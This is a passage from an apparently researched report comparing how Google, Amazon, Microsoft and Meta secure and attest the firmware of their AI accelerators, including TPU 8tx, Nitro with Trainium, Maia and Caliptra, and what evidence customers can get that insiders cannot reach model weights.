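On November 9, 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a system for customers such as governments and regulated companies that want to run AI models on their most sensitive data. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t. The two systems differ mainly in the machine around the accelerator. TPU 8tx has an AMD EPYC host processor instead of Google's own Axion, and a different network layout.

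Google has not explained why it chose AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's existing confidential virtual machines all run on AMD or Intel processors, and suggests that Google would have had to qualify new hardware before building an equivalent on Axion. AMD said in its own announcement the same day that Google's security experts had reviewed its security processor's firmware in depth.

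AMD's announcement also has the fullest public description of how the protection works. The AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The system verifies an accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to the protected memory. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results then stay encrypted in the host's memory and as they move between the host and the accelerators.

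AMD switches from the term encryption to "hardware isolation" when describing how data are protected while the TPU is computing. This probably means that the data sit unencrypted in the TPU's own memory, behind barriers that keep other software out. Neither company has publicly described those barriers.

AMD calls TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. That seems to conflict with the protection Google claimed for Trillium a year earlier. Both claims can be true if "cloud TPU" means a TPU that customers can rent and program themselves, since Private AI Compute is a service that Google runs.

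Customers could not yet use the system on November 14, 2026, when Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* marked it and the other three eighth-generation systems "Coming soon". Ironwood and Trillium were generally available. Tom's Hardware found no specifications, prices or shipping dates. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* reports Google's claim that the protection barely reduces performance, but outsiders have had no chance to measure it.

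It is also unclear what evidence a customer will get. AMD describes a check on the accelerator but doesn't say who performs it. If the customer's virtual machine performs it, the customer could in principle inspect the TPU's certificate and hashes. If Google's management software does, the customer learns only that Google accepted the result.

Google's control over the measurements also depends on the AMD technology. Google controls them under the older Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), but only partly under the newer SEV-SNP. AMD's announcement doesn't specify which of the two TPU 8tx uses, because it refers to "SEV", which is also the name for the whole family.

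These details will matter more once the machines run outside Google's own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centers, according to TechRadar. A company that put its model weights on such a machine would need protection from the data center's staff and a way to confirm that the protection was on.

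### How many devices have to report

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (May 2024) describes Google's method for checking composite devices, which are machines with several attesters. A "disaggregated" machine has several separate roots of trust, each responsible for one part. In Google's example, one root of trust measures what the main processor started, and another measures what a network card started.

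Google keeps a signed file, called a policy, for each machine. For every root of trust, the policy lists its unique hardware identity, the root certificate for its signatures, the firmware version it should run, the measurements it should report and its location in the machine. When a technician swaps a network card, Google has to generate a new policy, because the new card has a different identity. Each policy also has a serial number, which lets Google revoke outdated policies so that nobody can bring them back.

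Google runs the check at several points, including just before it gives a machine work:

1. The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, fetches the policy from the machine and confirms that Google signed it and has not revoked it.
2. The scheduler sends every root of trust a request with a fresh random number.
3. The baseboard management controller, or a similar part, passes on the requests and collects the signed answers.
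4. The scheduler checks each signature, identity, firmware version and measurement against the policy.
5. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials and the user's data. If anything fails, it gets no customer work, and Google's repair system tries to reinstall its software.

Google can store the policy on the machine being checked because the machine can't alter the file without invalidating Google's signature. Storing it there also means that the scheduler doesn't have to wait for a central database, which might be down. The management controller doesn't need to be trustworthy either, because although it can lose or delay an answer, it has no key to forge one.

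Google reports that most attestation failures come from faulty software releases, not attacks. When failures rise during a release, its systems stop the release automatically. A single failed attestation is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator who received reports of failures would regularly receive some with innocent causes.

The paper doesn't mention TPUs. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe a system that connects up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs, on 2,304 trays of four. If Google applies the same method to TPUs, a complete check of a system that size would need 9,216 signed answers from the TPUs alone, plus answers from the host processors, management controllers and network cards. One large training job can use all 9,216 TPUs at once, and a single TPU with altered firmware could leak the part of the model that it handles even if the other 9,215 passed.

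In RATS terms, Google's software supplies the reference values, verifies the evidence and acts on the result. Customers get a machine that passed Google's check, but the paper describes no step in which they receive the signed answers.

### Whom the design defends against

The September 2024 Titanium document names three kinds of attacker. The first two are rogue insiders, one with physical access, such as a repair technician, and one with logical access, such as an engineer who maintains the software. The third is an outsider who has gained initial access to the cloud, often through an employee's stolen account. The table lists some of their attacks and Google's stated defenses.

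| Attacker | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Insider with physical access | Freezes a memory module, takes it away and reads its contents | Memory encryption, on confidential machines and in some smaller sites |
| Insider with physical access | Swaps a flash chip for one with malicious firmware | Titan reports the changed measurement, and Google's systems block the machine |
| Insider with physical access | Plugs in malicious hardware | Google's circuit boards lack the usual connectors |
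| Insider with logical access | Sends out old firmware with a known hole | Titan rejects versions that Google has revoked |
| Outside attacker | Rents a whole server and tries to leave malicious code for the next customer | Google restarts the server between customers and checks its measurements |

A technician acting alone would have to get past several of these defenses, and Google requires more than one person to approve administrative actions, so a single stolen account isn't enough either. Savagaonkar and Porter wrote in 2017 that Titan can also sign audit logs together with a counter that only goes up, so even an insider with full control of a machine can't delete an entry without leaving a gap.

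The list does not include Google as a company. If its management decided to put a monitoring function into the boot firmware, or a court ordered it to, employees would write the code, the required number of people would approve it, Google would sign it with its key, and the automation system would add it to the approved versions. Titan would then verify the firmware correctly, and every server running it would keep its credential. The security system would even help with the rollout by shutting out any server that still ran the old version.

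Google designed these controls to keep its machines in the state it intends, and a company has little reason to defend its machines against its own decisions. This is a problem only when someone else wants to use the controls as evidence about Google.

Confidential computing is a partial exception, because its threat model includes Google's administrative access. Google says it protects against "unintended Google personnel access" and faulty automated actions. It can protect somewhat more when AMD or Intel makes the processor, since Google then doesn't hold the key used to vouch for the hardware. No outside company vouches for a TPU unless Google has brought one in.

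Savagaonkar and Porter wrote in 2017 that Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chance of hidden back doors. This makes sense for Google, which no longer has to trust a supplier's design, but a customer or regulator has to trust Google's design instead.

### What Google has not published about TPU firmware

The first gap in Google's public account is who controls the keys that sign TPU firmware. Google signs the firmware of Titan and of the processors that Titan protects, and it very probably signs TPU firmware for the machines in its own cloud. But the offline key and multiple approvals it describes are for Titan's firmware. Google has not published who can sign firmware for Ironwood or the eighth generation, how many people must agree, or whether its design partner Broadcom holds any of the keys. It also hasn't explained whether a company that buys TPUs can refuse an update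 or add its own key.

Google hasn't published a list of hashes for TPU firmware either. It must have something similar internally if it attests its TPUs as it attests other devices, because each machine's policy includes the expected measurements. Google already publishes signed firmware values for its virtual machines. In 2026, Google Cloud announced that it had worked with Apple, a large customer, on open-source host software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, so that outsiders can inspect the software that runs the service on Google's servers. Google named Titan, Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs as parts of that system, but did not name TPUs.

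Keeping the firmware secret would be a weak reason to withhold the TPU hashes, because a hash reveals almost nothing about the code it was computed from. Google also endorses Kerckhoffs's principle in its Titanium document, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Even without the source code or an audit, outsiders could use a list of hashes to notice when two customers' TPUs ran different firmware, or when Google changed the firmware without announcing it.

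By mid-November 2026, Google had not documented any way for a customer to get a report signed by the TPU. Google Cloud offers an attestation service for its confidential computing environments. But on September 8, 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* still listed a restriction against attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines, and TechRadar found the restriction in place after the announcement of TPU 8tx. Customers could attach certain Nvidia GPUs, but they couldn't join machines with those GPUs into clusters.

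Ironwood's hardware suggests that the chip no longer prevents customers from checking a TPU themselves. A TPU that can authenticate itself to its host could in principle also respond to a random number sent by a customer. Google would have to pass the request to the TPU, publish the root certificate for verifying the TPU's signature, and release the hashes to compare with the response. TPU 8tx would be the natural product for this, and its technical documentation, once Google releases it, should show whether customers can run this check or only Google can.

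## How does Amazon secure the servers that hold Trainium chips?

Amazon secures these servers with the Nitro System, a set of cards, chips and software that it designed. Like Google's Titan, the Nitro hardware checks a server's firmware before the main processors can start. It also handles the server's networking, storage and management, so Amazon's staff don't need to log in to the machine. Since September 2025, customers have been able to get signed evidence about the software they run on the server. The Nitro documents contain much less about the Trainium chip's own firmware and memory.

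The fullest account is the whitepaper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, whose current version dates from February 2024 (AWS, 2024). AWS rents out computers, which it calls instances, through a service called EC2. Every instance type it has launched since the beginning of 2018 runs on Nitro.

### The parts of the Nitro System

AWS started Nitro partly to free up computing power, according to a machine-made transcript of an AWS talk that Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. In the older design, the processors that ran customers' virtual machines also handled networking, storage, monitoring and management. AWS moved these jobs to separate hardware one at a time. By the end, the main processors ran almost nothing but customers' work, and AWS could shut its own staff out of them.

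The whitepaper's chapter on hardware, AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, describes three parts.

Nitro Cards are small computers on separate boards, each with its own AWS-designed processor and firmware. The main one, the Nitro Controller, manages the server and is its root of trust. Other cards connect the customer's machine to storage and the network, and encrypt the data that passes through them. The encryption keys are unencrypted only in the cards' own memory, which neither AWS's operators nor the customer's programs can access.

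The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main circuit board, next to the processors that run customers' programs. It follows the Nitro Controller's instructions and controls what can write to the board's firmware.

The Nitro Hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines. AWS left out of it most of what an intruder would look for, including network software, a general-purpose file system and a shell (the program that lets an administrator type commands).

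### What happens at power-on

The order of events matters because each part vouches for the next:

1. The Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset, along with the baseboard management controller if the server has one. Neither can run anything yet.
2. The Nitro Controller starts from its boot ROM, the read-only code built into its processor.
3. This code measures and verifies the Controller's early firmware, which sits in flash memory attached to the Controller.
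4. If nothing has changed, keys locked in a TPM unlock further keys, which in turn open the data that the Controller needs to continue. These include an encrypted drive with the firmware for the whole server.
5. The Controller verifies the main board's boot firmware, the management controller's firmware and what AWS calls all other system firmware.
6. The Controller tells the Nitro Security Chip to release the main processors, which start from the firmware that it has just checked.
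7. If the server is to run virtual machines, the Controller supplies a signed copy of the hypervisor. To the main board, this copy looks like a read-only start-up drive.

If an attacker alters the Controller's early firmware, the keys stay locked at step 4, so the Controller can't read the rest of its data, and AWS takes the server out of service before it runs any customer's work. This is the sealing described in the first section, which Google uses to protect a machine's network credential. Amazon uses it to protect the firmware that the machine needs to start.

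Sealing also makes a stolen drive useless, since its key depends on the TPM and the Controller's secure boot. For Outposts, the AWS servers in customers' buildings, AWS adds a Nitro Security Key, another part that the Controller needs to unlock the drive. An AI Factory, which also stands in a customer's building, would also need protection against theft.

The sequence can't reveal a mistake in the boot ROM, because nothing checks that code before it runs. AWS has therefore used formal methods, which prove mathematically how a program behaves, on the Controller's boot code. It has also proved that the part of the Controller that reads commands from the network has no memory errors, whatever input it receives.

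### Servers rented without a hypervisor

AWS also rents out "bare metal" instances, which are whole servers without the hypervisor that cloud companies commonly rely on to block malicious writes to the boot firmware. On an ordinary server, a customer with full control of the processors could write malicious code into that firmware and then end the rental, leaving the code to run beneath the next customer's operating system.

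On a Nitro server, the Nitro Security Chip prevents the main processors from updating the firmware, even if the customer controls those processors completely. The chip sits on the slow internal connections to the flash chips and other permanent storage for firmware, and intercepts every operation on them. Updates have to go through the Nitro Controller, which the customer doesn't control.

The Nitro Cards add a second barrier. A bare-metal customer reaches storage and the network only through the cards, and so never connects directly to the internal network AWS uses to manage its servers.

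The Security Chip still blocks the main processors from writing to firmware when a hypervisor is running. An attacker who broke out of a virtual machine and took over the hypervisor could not use those processors to change the firmware.

### Where Trainium fits

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs in 2015 after working with it on early Nitro technology. Annapurna designs the Nitro hardware, the Graviton processors and the Trainium chips, so the same group of engineers is responsible for both the accelerator and the root of trust in its server.

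When a customer rents a Trainium instance, the Nitro Hypervisor assigns the chips to the customer's virtual machine, which then sends them data and programs. The hypervisor also handles some of the accelerators' hardware errors.

It is less clear how the Trainium chip starts. Step 5 of the start-up sequence covers "all other system firmware", and AWS also says the Controller is responsible for the firmware loaded onto the server's other components. Read literally, both statements include Trainium. But AWS's examples are the main board's boot firmware and the management controller, and the chapter mentions Trainium only as one of Annapurna's products. The general wording makes it likely that the Controller plays some part in checking Trainium firmware, but it doesn't show whether the chip has its own boot ROM, signature check or key to identify itself.

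AWS's statements about memory have a similar gap. AWS writes on its confidential computing page that it always encrypts instance memory on servers with Graviton2, AMD Milan, Intel Ice Lake or later processors. These are all host processors. The statement doesn't mention an accelerator's own memory, which holds the model's weights while the chip works.

The table compares what the Nitro documents contain about the server with what they contain about the chip.

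| Subject | Nitro hardware and host | Trainium chip |
|---|---|---|
| First code to run | Boot ROM in the Nitro Controller | Not described |
| Check before firmware runs | By the Nitro Controller | Possibly by the Nitro Controller |
| Signing key for firmware | In AWS's automated build system | Probably the same |
| Memory encryption | Yes, on the listed processors | Not stated |
| Separation of customers | By the Nitro Hypervisor | By the Nitro Hypervisor, which assigns the chip |
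| Promise of no operator access | Yes | Yes, for data sent to the chip |

According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member and one experienced EC2 engineer review every change. An automated system then builds the software, tests it and signs it with a private key that can't be used in any other way. The system logs each signature, and AWS installs the new release in stages across its regions.

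At Amazon, people approve the code and an automated system then uses the key to sign it, whereas Google requires several people to approve each use of its key for Titan firmware. An attacker who controlled Amazon's build system might be able to get malicious firmware signed without anyone approving the signature, although the log should record it.

### How a customer gets evidence from a Trainium server

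In September 2025, AWS (2025) launched EC2 Instance Attestation, which lets customers verify that an instance is running the software they expect. AWS already offered attestation for Nitro Enclaves, which are small isolated machines that customers split off from their own instances, with no outside network connection or permanent storage. But companies with AI workloads wanted accelerators, fast networking and lots of storage. An enclave with all of these would have been much like an ordinary instance, so AWS brought attestation to ordinary instances.

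The presenters of the 2025 talk confirmed that the feature works on Trainium2. Suppose an AI developer wants to run a model there without exposing its weights to anyone who might log in to the machine, including its own staff:

1. The developer builds a machine image, a file containing the operating system and programs from which a new instance starts. AWS calls it an Attestable AMI if it comes with a hash that represents all its contents.
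2. A tool from AWS calculates the reference values from the image.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the reference values in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), as a condition for using the key.
4. The developer starts the image on a Trainium2 server. NitroTPM, a virtual TPM attached to the instance, records hashes while the instance starts.
5. The instance requests an attestation document, which contains the recorded hashes and can include a public key from the instance. The Nitro Hypervisor signs it.
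6. The instance sends the document to KMS, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with the reference values.
7. If they match, KMS sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this instance can read it.

If someone changes the programs in the image, the hashes no longer match, and KMS refuses the request.

A matching hash shows only that the right image started, so the image itself must be built to keep people out. The presenters advised customers not to install the usual remote-login program, rather than just disabling it. They also recommended leaving out unnecessary software, adding a firewall inside the instance and making the file systems read-only. If staff still need to manage the instance, the developer can write a small set of commands for them, with authentication and logging for each one.

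The read-only file systems also help because they make it harder for an intruder to change programs on a running instance. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the hashes describe the instance as it first started, so an instance altered after that could still get its key from KMS until the next restart.

### What the document measures and who signs it

The attestation document contains hashes in numbered registers. AWS tells KMS customers to check registers 4 and 12 for an ordinary boot, or register 7 if they use secure boot. In standard TPM practice, register 4 records the program that starts the operating system, while register 7 records the secure boot settings and the keys allowed to sign software. A condition that checks only register 7 might therefore accept a different image signed with the same key.

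AWS controls the earliest boot code, which registers 0 and 1 would normally cover. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, these two registers always contain constant values so that AWS can update the code safely. Customers therefore don't have to change their reference values after every AWS update, but they also can't tell from these registers whether AWS has changed the code. Google, by comparison, publishes signed values for the firmware of its virtual machines.

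AWS can also replace the hypervisor while customers' programs keep running, with almost no effect on their speed. The registers that customers check would stay the same, because they describe the customer's image.

For the same reason, they can't cover Trainium firmware. AWS's *Compute PCR measurements for a custom AMI* shows that the tool calculates the reference values for registers 4, 7 and 12 from a file containing the customer's operating system kernel. The developer could run the tool on a computer with no Trainium chip. If Trainium firmware affected these registers, the tool's values would not match those from the running instance, and the procedure would fail. Two Trainium servers with different chip firmware must therefore give the same values for the same image.

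The other registers are unlikely to cover the Trainium firmware, because they also describe the instance. Some component would have to read the firmware, hash it and pass the result to NitroTPM, and AWS's description of the procedure includes no such step.

One of the presenters said that NitroTPM measures everything about the instance and pointed out that his slide showed the AI chip inside the protected boundary. The slide is best read as a claim about isolation. The hypervisor reserves the Trainium chip for one customer's instance, so the chip belongs inside the boundary, but this doesn't mean anything has measured its firmware.

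A customer's own program could read the firmware version from the chip. The image hash would show that the program was the approved one, but not that the version the chip reported was correct. To verify that, the customer would need the chip to sign its own measurements, as Google's Ironwood TPU appears able to do.

The Nitro Hypervisor signs the attestation document, and Amazon certifies the hypervisor's signing key. AWS's *验证 NitroTPM 认证文档*, the Chinese edition of its guide to checking these documents, explains that Amazon publishes the certificate authority behind the signatures. Customers can therefore check the documents with another company's key service, or one they build themselves, instead of relying on KMS.

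In RATS terms, the customer supplies the reference values and can also run the verifier. Amazon is still the endorser, and its hypervisor signs the evidence. NitroTPM would not count as "hardware attested" under Google Cloud's definition, because Amazon controls it.

### Amazon's claim that its operators have no access

AWS states that its operators have no mechanism to access a Nitro-based instance or the data that customers send to an accelerator. AWS CEO Matt Garman repeated this claim in a conference speech on December 1, 2026, emphasizing that even Amazon's employees can't access customers' data on its servers, according to Rediff's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Unveils Vision For AI Agentic Era* (2026).

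AWS's operators can run only a fixed set of administrative commands, whereas an administrator of an ordinary server can usually log in with full control and read any program's memory. The AWS server checks that each command comes from an authorized person and logs it, and no command returns a customer's data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that even the most privileged operators can't get around these limits. An operator could still use the commands to disrupt a customer's work.

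This is a strong design against a dishonest employee. An operator who can't run code on a Trainium server's host can't use the host to copy data from the accelerator, which closes the most obvious route to the chip. Other possible routes include the chip's own firmware, its debugging connections and the links that carry data between chips. AWS's promise covers data sent to the accelerator whichever route someone might use, but its published explanation of how it keeps that promise is mainly about the host and the Nitro Cards.

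Nitro's controls, like Google's, protect against individual employees but not against the company itself, because AWS could sign new firmware with a different set of commands.

In conference slides, AWS (2026) described claims without assurance as "veneer security" and listed the support for its own claims: the Nitro whitepaper, a review by the British security company NCC Group, a whitepaper on a new hypervisor component, and AWS's service terms. The service terms make the restriction on operator access part of the contract, so a customer may have a legal claim if Amazon breaks it, but they don't help the customer detect a breach.

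### What NCC Group reviewed in 2023

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review the design of the Nitro System, and the work continued into the first quarter of 2023. The report, dated April 11, 2023, is by Redford and Kuan (2023), and its Italian edition is titled *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza*. It assesses seven claims by AWS:

1. No employee can log in to the server beneath an instance.
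2. No administrative command can access customers' content on that server.
3. No employee can access content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network drives.
4. No employee can access encrypted data sent over the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs the use of these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

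Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven and found no gaps that contradicted them.

Redford and Kuan give some details that AWS's own summary omits. To use an administrative command, an operator needs a digital token that works only for specified machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so Redford and Kuan compare a malicious insider's potential damage to that of a small hardware failure. The design has no emergency procedure for switching off the protections. It also doesn't let operators install a special software version on one customer's instance, which would make it harder to spy on a single customer without changing other customers' software too.

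Redford and Kuan reviewed the administrative commands, the processes for developing and deploying them, and the powers of operators and other employees. They did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the cards' firmware and software, or the physical security of the data centers. They also did not fully examine what an attacker with physical access to the cards could do. None of the seven claims mentions accelerators.

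Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, watched shared screens and read internal documents that they could not copy. They ran no practical tests and did not examine the implementation in depth. They say they can't confirm that AWS's statements were accurate or that the real system matches the design.

Liguori's summary that NCC Group "affirmed our claims" is fair if the claims are about the design. The report is good evidence that AWS has a coherent plan for keeping its operators out, because experienced reviewers looked for contradictions in the plan over several months. It is only weak evidence about the machines in service, and even weaker in late 2026, because it describes the system as it was in early 2023, before EC2 Instance Attestation.

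### Mathematical proofs about the hypervisor

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about the Nitro Isolation Engine, one of the parts that NCC Group did not assess. This small component of the Nitro Hypervisor controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and connected devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. A flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not be enough to expose a customer's data.

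AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and has used formal verification to prove that it works as intended. Unlike a test, which checks one situation at a time, a proof covers every possible state and input, as long as its assumptions hold. The work comprises about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, according to *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement on a mailing list for researchers. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks each step of the proofs, so readers don't have to trust that AWS's engineers made no logical mistakes.

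Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the properties that AWS has proved. Verified commands do what their specification requires. The code has no runtime errors and no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area. The engine also preserves confidentiality and integrity, meaning no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

The proof of confidentiality uses a version of an idea called noninterference. Imagine two copies of a server that differ only in a secret inside one virtual machine. Write s and t for their states, and s ≈ t if an outside observer can't tell them apart. In its simplest form, the proof has to establish the following for every step that the system can take:

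if s ≈ t, then next(s) ≈ next(t)

The two servers look the same at the start, so they look the same after every step. The observer never sees anything that depends on the secret.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly and that the Rust compiler correctly translates the engine's source code into instructions for the processor. The mathematical model also has to match the real system. Even if the proof is valid, a processor could leak secrets through an effect missing from the model, such as small differences in timing.

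The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine either. The mailing-list announcement describes them as covering all operations, but Saidi's later account limits them to the core commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Saidi's account is safer to rely on because it describes the released product and adds that AWS will extend the proofs to the engine's other major components. Outsiders can't check whether AWS proved the right statements about the right code until AWS lets third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which it plans to do.

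The engine runs only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor, which became generally available in June 2026. It is unclear whether any Trainium server has a Graviton5. BestHub, a website whose reliability is hard to judge, reports that Amazon has put Trainium, Graviton and Nitro chips on a single board, but it doesn't specify the Graviton generation. AWS's 2026 slides describe an architecture for isolation "across all AWS workloads", which is broader than the availability Saidi describes for the engine.

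Even on a Graviton5 server, the proofs would cover the part of the hypervisor that decides which virtual machine can use a Trainium chip, but not the chip's firmware, which presumably counts as part of the hardware that the proofs assume to be correct.

### Whether the December 2026 announcements change this

AWS presented Trainium3SR, its seventh-generation Nitro Cards and new details of Trainium4 at its annual conference in early December 2026. The published descriptions are almost entirely about performance. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Garman said Nitro v7 has four times the bandwidth of the previous version and Trainium4 is faster than AWS had projected. He mentioned Nitro's security only in general terms. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) repeats the claim of zero operator access but doesn't report a new root of trust or form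 of attestation.

Trainium3SR divides each request between two kinds of chip, so information derived from the user's input has to pass from one to the other over Amazon's network. A customer with confidential documents would want to know whether Amazon encrypts that connection.

Hardwareluxx reports that Amazon's Ergo, the first model to use both chips, is available in that mode through Bedrock. Bedrock customers don't build the machine image or start the instance, so they can't use EC2 Instance Attestation as the developer in the example did.

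A related product, Nitro Sandboxes, brings attestation to smaller workloads. It runs each workload in its own small virtual machine, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), which doesn't mention Trainium. An optional confidential mode releases keys only after a successful attestation. But sandboxes can't access a GPU directly, which rules out many AI workloads.

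Nitro v7 could matter more than the announcements suggest, because the Nitro Controller is a Nitro Card, and a new generation may have a different boot ROM, keys or start-up sequence. The whitepaper describes the most recent hardware as of February 2024, and AWS would have to update it to show whether the same sequence applies to the new cards.

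## What have Microsoft, Meta and others disclosed, and which designs are open?

Microsoft has described the security hardware in its servers in some detail, but its main publications on the Maia accelerators barely cover how the chips start or who signs their firmware. Press coverage of Meta's latest talk on MTIA doesn't mention security. Outsiders can learn more about Caliptra and OpenTitan, two roots of trust whose designs are public. Chip makers build Caliptra into larger chips, while OpenTitan is mainly a separate security chip.

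### The security hardware in Microsoft's servers

Microsoft's closest equivalent to Google's Titan is a security chip called Cerberus. Each one has its own cryptographic identity, and a Microsoft certificate authority vouches for it. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* outlines how a server gets into Azure, the company's cloud:

1. Cerberus checks the firmware of the server's components against a manifest, a list of authorized versions.
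2. It sends a measurement of the platform to Microsoft's Host Attestation Service.
3. The service validates the measurement and decides whether the server may join Azure and run customers' work.

In RATS terms, Microsoft is the endorser, the verifier and the relying party, much as Google is for Titan. The page does not describe any step in which a customer receives the measurements.

Cerberus can measure components including the host, the management controller and "all peripherals". That should cover a Maia chip, which is a peripheral of its host processor, but the page doesn't name Maia. Amazon says that Nitro verifies "all other system firmware", but it is similarly unclear whether that includes Trainium's firmware.

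In August 2025, Microsoft described several newer parts that work alongside Cerberus or extend it. Azure Boost, which resembles Amazon's Nitro Cards, moves Azure's management software off the main processors and onto a separate controller. The controller gives a server access to Azure only if the server has an approved security configuration. Another module contains Hydra, a management controller with a root of trust that authenticates and measures the controller's firmware. Microsoft also runs a transparency log, Code Transparency Services, for firmware from its own teams and from suppliers. A log entry for every release of Maia firmware would be useful to outsiders, but Microsoft didn't say in this description whether the log includes Maia.

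The Azure Integrated HSM, a hardware security module for encryption keys, is the part with the most public documentation. Cloud companies usually keep such modules in central clusters that servers contact over the network. Kelly (2025) explained in the Hot Chips conference talk *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* that Microsoft was instead putting one in every new Azure server.

Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced that the module's firmware was available on GitHub, along with an outside audit report. It also claimed that customers and regulators can verify cryptographically that "approved hardware, firmware, and configurations are in place". This is stronger than a contractual promise, but Microsoft presumably decides what counts as approved, and the announcement doesn't mention Maia.

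Even if every Maia server has one of these modules, the modules protect keys, not the accelerator. Suppose an AI developer stores encrypted model weights in Azure and keeps the key in the module. Nobody can copy the key, but the Maia chip can only compute with decrypted weights. Once those are loaded, their safety depends on Maia's firmware, memory and debugging connections.

### What Microsoft has published about Maia

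The first generation, Maia 100, has at least some security hardware. *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024), a set of slides for Hot Chips, includes a diagram of the chip with a block labeled "Security Management". The slides don't explain the block, which could be anything from a complete root of trust to a few circuits for storing keys. They also don't cover secure boot, firmware signing or attestation.

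The slides are clearer about how Maia 100 protects network traffic. A built-in encryption engine can protect user data as it travels between chips. It uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and detects whether anyone has altered it in transit. This removes one place where an insider could copy readable data.

ServeTheHome's report on the same talk, *Microsoft Maia 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024), says the chip has "confidential compute capabilities". That phrase normally implies a trusted execution environment with attestation, which is more than the slides show. The reporter may have heard it from the speakers or inferred it from the diagram.

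*Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes the second generation's arithmetic units, memory, networking, cooling and software at length, but doesn't discuss a root of trust, secure boot or attestation. It doesn't mention encryption between chips either, although Microsoft may well have carried that over from Maia 100.

According to Microsoft, Azure's control plane, the software that manages the whole cloud, distributes new firmware to Maia chips across the fleet with little disruption to running work. Microsoft therefore controls what Maia runs and can change it quickly, and the post doesn't describe any way for a customer to notice. Operators can also monitor and recover the chip through a separate internal management channel, even when its data connections are busy. Someone judging the risk from insiders would want to know whether that channel can be used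 to read the chip's memory.

There is indirect evidence that Maia 200 servers contain the usual Azure security parts. Dighe and Levin write that the system shares its rack, power and mechanical design with Azure's GPU servers and uses the same management tools. It would be odd for Microsoft to remove Cerberus or Azure Boost from these machines alone. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200*, a secondary report on the launch, mentions chip-level and rack-level security features but doesn't specify them.

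Microsoft discussed Maia 200 again at Hot Chips in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calls this the company's deepest presentation on the chip's architecture, but mentions no security features. As with Google's talk on its eighth-generation TPUs, this omission is only weak evidence that the chip lacks them. Whalen (2026) also announced a Microsoft paper on Maia for a circuit-design conference in February 2026, which might describe the chip's internal parts in more detail.

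Customers mostly use Maia through a service. Microsoft planned to use Maia 200 to run models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for its Foundry platform and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Kelly's 2025 list of Azure's confidential computing products includes virtual machines based on AMD, Intel and Nvidia hardware, but none based on Maia. The list predates Maia 200, so it doesn't show what Microsoft has offered since.

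### Meta's MTIA

Meta presented the MTIA 300 and 400 at the same conference. The MTIA 300 trains Meta's recommendation models, and the MTIA 400 runs trained models, including generative ones. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the talk, including the memory system and performance figures, but doesn't mention a root of trust, signed firmware or attestation.

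This evidence is weak because it comes from a live write-up of one talk, but it does show how much software an MTIA chip has to load. The MTIA 400 contains a grid of processing elements, each with two small general-purpose processors, and more such processors manage communication. Altered code on any of them might misdirect data without involving the host.

Meta also has less commercial reason than Google or Amazon to document such protections, because it designs MTIA for its own work and does not rent the chips to outside customers who could ask for evidence. A regulator might still want that evidence but could not rely on customers to demand it.

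### How Caliptra works

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022, a design for a block of circuits that a company can build into its own processor, GPU or accelerator. The design's source files are public. The block has its own small processor and memory, so it can check the rest of the chip from the inside.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, part of the specification from the organization that hosts the project, classes the block as a root of trust for measurement. Read-only code runs first. It follows a scheme called DICE, in which the secret for each stage depends on the secret of the stage before and on the software about to run. In simplified form:

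next secret = hash(current secret ∥ hash of the next program)

The first secret is unique to the chip. If someone changes one byte of the next program, the chip derives a different secret and therefore a different signing key. The altered program never receives the secret needed to derive the original program's key, so it can't sign with that key. Each stage can also certify the next stage's key together with the hash of the program that will use it, so a verifier can follow the certificates from the chip's identity.

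Caliptra measures its own firmware first, then the firmware of the chip around it. It can also authorize firmware updates. Slides from Hot Chips (2023) show that Caliptra erases its secrets when someone switches on the chip's debugging connections.

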